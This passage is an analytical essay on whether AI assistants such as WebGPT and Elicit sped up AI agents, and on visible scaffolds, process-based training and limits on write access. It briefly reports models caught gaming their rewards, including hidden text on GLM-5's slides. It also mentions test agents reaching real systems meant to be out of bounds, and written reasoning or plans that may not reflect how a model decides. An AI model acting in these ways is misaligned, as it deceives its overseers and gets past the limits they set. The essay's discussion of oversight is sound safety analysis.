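Habryka was right about the direction of research. OpenAI trained deep research through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, and academic groups trained many smaller search agents in similar ways. His claim that WebGPT would draw people into this research is much harder to confirm. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't credit WebGPT when they introduced their screen-controlling models. Someone in the 2022 thread pointed out that Facebook had connected a language model to a search engine before OpenAI did, which suggested that OpenAI was following the field. Another participant replied that WebGPT could do much more with its web access. Both points are correct, so Facebook's earlier work weakens Habryka's claim but doesn't refute it.

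Hilton had expected WebGPT's emphasis on human feedback to set it apart from ordinary capabilities research, but human feedback turned out to be the part that later search agents could most easily do without. Search-R1 learned from automatic checks of its answers, and newer methods that also check citations use a language model as the judge. Other developers could therefore adopt the browsing without the human oversight that had been Hilton's reason for the project.

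Truthfulness remains far from Hilton's target. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, many cited pages failed to support the claims attached to them. A claim can be true even when its citation is wrong, so these failures don't directly measure negligent falsehoods. Still, a system that met Hilton's standard would be unlikely to fail so often.

Companies have clearly crossed the line that Hilton drew in their products. Operator could submit orders and send emails in January 2025. It is less clear whether they have crossed it in training. Kimi K3, for example, practised office work in imitations of real services, so its training tasks had no real-world side effects and stayed within the wording of Hilton's line. But the model still learns the skills needed to cause such effects, and someone can connect it to a real inbox afterwards.

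In 2026, agents under test reached real systems that their developers had meant to keep out of bounds, which gave both sides some support on isolation. Christiano could cite this as evidence that isolation offers little protection against a capable model. Habryka could reply that the harm came through outside access, which developers should have guarded more carefully. Neither reading supports relying on an isolated environment that nobody monitors.

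Christiano had also expected that if people caught a successor to WebGPT gaming its reward, they would learn a lot and it would do almost no harm. Developers have since caught many models doing this, and some cases, such as the hidden text on GLM-5's slides, taught useful lessons and did little harm. But the risk is no longer negligible when the agent can reach other people's computers.

### The safety case for visible scaffolds

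In 2023, Christiano argued that some progress on language model agents might even be good for safety. He used the term for systems whose parts each do a task people can understand and communicate in ways people can follow. He was writing at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, to explain why he wanted the team to publish more of its findings.

A flight-booking agent of this kind might use one model call to write a plan, a second to compare fares and a third to check the chosen fare against the traveller's instructions. The plan and the comparison are ordinary text, so a person or another program can read them before the agent pays. A larger model might make the same choice in one step, leaving only the booking to read. Christiano concluded that, for a given level of ability, AI is safer when more of that ability comes from the scaffold and less from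 the model's size.

Others developed this idea by asking where an agent's goal-directed behaviour comes from. The model might be imitating a goal-directed person from its training text. Further training might have selected for whatever gets results, in which case nobody may know exactly what its goal is. Or a developer might have written the goal into the scaffold, where people can read and change it. On this view, it is fine to train a model to give truthful and helpful answers at each step, but risky to train it for overall success at long tasks in the outside world. Combining the two also has a drawback, because rewarding success in training may encourage the model to write plans that look good to a reader but don't reflect how it makes decisions.

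Christiano's second argument was that improving agents early would slow later progress by using up some of the easy improvements. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. If good scaffolds could make existing models much more useful, someone would eventually build them, and abilities would then jump suddenly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was open to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. On that estimate, a project that brings agents forward by 60 days has a lasting effect of 30 days, or anywhere from 6 to 60 across his range.

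He didn't think this justified a rush to build agents. He was unsure whether faster progress on them was good overall, and he strongly discouraged pursuing it as a safety strategy. The 2023 estimate also depends on agents being neglected, because in his model heavy investment makes the amount given back smaller or even negative. Several large companies are now training agents, so the estimate probably no longer applies.

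### Whether training absorbs the visible structure

Habryka replied that Christiano's definition didn't fit the agents that companies were likely to build. He expected companies to train models end to end on complicated, game-like tasks, rewarding the final result and letting the model work out the steps. The planning would then move inside the model, where it is much harder to inspect. He also doubted that dividing up a task helped much even in 2023. He said that AutoGPT didn't really work, and that he knew of no fair example in which calling a model separately for each part of a problem beat a well-written prompt.

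Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Its creators had shown that parts of its scaffold mattered by removing them one at a time. Habryka agreed that this was a good example, but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result mainly through training. The commenter thought that for many tasks, someone would build a clumsy scaffold that worked passably before anyone trained a model to do well without one.

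AI research assistants began as pipelines, but planning and the choice of tools have since largely moved into the model's weights, roughly as Habryka predicted.

Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. The Search-R1 results suggest otherwise. Repeated search performed worse than a single search without training, but training made it the best method tested.

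His prediction that the gap between answering directly and using tools would widen held up better. Before training, the prompted search system beat the model without search by 5.8 points. After training, the model with search led the one without it by 15.5 points. The change looks smaller if we start from ordinary RAG, which was already 12.3 points ahead. In these tests, tools became more valuable, but people no longer had to write out the steps for using them.

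Even with a fully trained agent, every tool call passes through the scaffold, so a developer can record which pages the agent opened and what it bought. Nakano and colleagues counted this as an advantage of WebGPT over GPT-3, because anyone could inspect the whole browsing process. But a record of actions doesn't include the agent's reasons. If an agent compares three fares and buys the second cheapest, the log contains only the three prices and the purchase. In a system built from separate steps, the comparison is a document that a developer can read and the next step has to use.

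Models also write out their reasoning, which might fill this gap. Habryka predicted that this writing would reflect a model's actual reasoning less accurately as models improved. A later commenter disagreed, citing research in which models did badly at combining even two facts without writing anything down, which would make it hard for them to carry out a complicated hidden plan. Habryka answered that models solve plenty of problems without writing out the steps, and that DeepSeek's written reasoning already contained odd things. Both claims can be true if models need to write only for the hardest problems, but then the written reasoning would not show how they made easier decisions.

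Christiano suggested a compromise that he called process-based reinforcement learning. A reviewer scores each proposed action, perhaps after reading a justification, and the action's results don't affect the score. For example, a booking agent would earn its reward when the reviewer approves the choice of fare, whereas ordinary training might give the reward when the airline returns a booking reference. The agent gains nothing from a trick that works if the reviewer would reject it. The method is limited by the reviewer's judgment, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that it couldn't compete without some use of results. Most of the agents described so far learned from results, such as tests that pass or answers that match.

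### Ought's case for reasoning tools

Ought, which developed Elicit, had a broader argument for building tools for people. It expected AI to keep growing and wanted to steer that growth towards good reasoning, so that AI would help more with research, forecasting, planning and decisions than with persuasion, keeping people hooked on products, or military robots. By this argument, Ought could speed up AI in general and still do good, provided the helpful uses gained more than the harmful ones.

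A commenter on another forum objected that good reasoning is about as general as an ability can be. Someone could use it to design military robots, and an AI could use it to pursue a pointless and destructive goal of its own. The commenter worried less about narrow systems such as a chess program, but added that AlphaZero, which had mastered chess, seemed more general than expected.

Ought answered that every tool has some use outside its main purpose, but usually works less well there than a tool made for the job. It thought misuse was easier to deal with than alignment, because companies already handle similar problems. It said it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit, and that Elicit's reasoning tools could help judge whether a use was acceptable. The commenter then asked whether Ought would hesitate if it couldn't monitor its users, and whether Elicit might speed up research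 on more powerful AI.

Elicit's later history gives some support to each side. Other companies' agents can now call its research steps, so parts of a tool built for careful readers ended up in agents. But these parts are fairly specialised, as one would expect if Ought's argument is right. For example, a step that checks whether a study randomly assigned its participants is much more useful for a medical review than for a weapons project.

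Monitoring has probably become harder, though. A person who uses Elicit directly types a whole question, while an agent may send only a request for papers about a certain toxin. The same request could come from a hospital or a would-be poisoner, and Elicit may never receive the part of the task that would show which.

Ought's preference for visible steps has lasted less well than its choice of subject. Elicit now has a model generate the steps, and Ought's developers had thought that training on final results would probably win in the end. Habryka largely agreed with them about this but responded differently.

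### What agents would have lacked otherwise

To decide whether a product for people sped up agents, we need to know when agents would have had the technique without it:

```
advance = date agents would have had it without the product
          - date they had it with the product
```

Reuse shows when an agent's developers adopted a tool, but not when they would have had one otherwise. For example, an assistant's developers might publish a flight search tool in 2023, and an agent's developers might adopt it in 2025. If the second team could have written its own in three weeks, the first team sped up the agent's development by three weeks at most, even though it published its tool two years earlier.

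Work on assistants probably did little to advance the ideas and formats used in agents. Researchers were training web agents years before ChatGPT, and AutoGPT worked without function calling. WebGPT's basic idea had also been published earlier. Nakano and colleagues note in the WebGPT paper that in 2019 Yuan and colleagues suggested answering questions from the whole web as a possible next step.

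Trained skills are a better candidate, because they take far more money and computation to reproduce. OpenAI could reuse the research skills it had developed for deep research when it built ChatGPT agent. Without deep research, it might have trained those skills for the agent directly, but that would have taken time. The company also learned from users' requests to Operator how often people wanted research and action together, which it would not otherwise have known.

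Products can also speed up the development of agents even if agents reuse none of their components. If Christiano was right that money and attention drive most of the acceleration, then a popular assistant helps to pay for the next model, which will also run agents. Even a translation app with no tools could have this effect. Christiano meant his argument to play down the importance of WebGPT, but it makes successful consumer products look more important. It also means that counting the components agents have reused could miss much of the influence of assistants.

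The comparison changes again when several companies make the same choice. Suppose four companies each plan to launch a browsing agent within a month of one another. If one holds back, users wait a month at most, so each company's own decision hardly matters. If all four hold back, browsing agents might arrive years later. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a much better excuse for one small team than for an industry. A participant in the 2023 discussion warned against a situation in which every major lab builds something risky because it expects the others to.

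Even if agents arrive much earlier, that doesn't prove harm. An agent that arrives a year early might only do simple tasks badly, such as booking flights, or it might expose a security problem while models are still too weak to do much damage. Someone who thinks the earlier arrival was harmful has to explain what people would have done with the extra time. Habryka's answer was alignment research, which he thought would go more slowly once models were learning from actions on the internet. Christiano expected this particular project to make little difference, because he thought the main danger came from something else.

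### What a builder could do differently

A developer who accepts some of Habryka's concern can keep building assistants and put more work into the parts that are useful only when a person uses them. For example, a display that places each claim beside the sentence that supports it helps a reader judge a report, but an agent gains nothing from the layout. Improving the model's general ability to search helps both the reader and the agent. Hilton considered a version of this choice when he noted that work on truthful models could continue with less agentic methods than WebGPT's.

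One problem with this option is that parts made for people can end up being used for agents. WebGPT's references were meant to help human raters, and later researchers used citations to train search agents automatically. The option also doesn't affect how much money a successful product brings in. It may be most useful when a team is choosing between two features of similar value to its users, because the team then gives up little if its guess about agents is wrong.

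A developer can also limit write access, the ability to change anything outside the model. A travel assistant could search fares and fill a basket but leave the payment to the traveller. During training, the developer could use copies of websites so mistakes don't affect real shops or inboxes.

Christiano objected that such limits add little safety with a very capable AI and make a weaker one less useful. That may be true of the catastrophes he had in mind, but it doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes. An agent that can't upload files can't publish someone's secret key, even if its developers aligned it badly. A more practical objection is that other people can undo the limit. If the travel assistant's search is available through MCP, anyone can connect it to an agent that also has a payment tool. The original developer has then made only its own product safer, and it loses any customers who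 prefer an agent that finishes the job.

The last option is to withhold general components, such as a trained model or its training method. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* recommends particular caution about publication and deployment, because truthful models are commercially valuable and could attract more investment in scaling. Withholding is likely to work better for trained skills than for interfaces, which are much easier to copy.

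Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that publishing information about what models can do brings 5 to 10 times as much benefit as harm. One commenter added that safety researchers who keep quiet about new abilities may leave their colleagues unprepared, and thought that agents like AutoGPT had already surprised many of them. Neither argument requires a company to publish everything. It could report, for example, that its agent completes 40% of a set of long tasks, and describe how the agent fails, without releasing the training method. But competitors would still learn that the approach works, which may be the most valuable information in the report.
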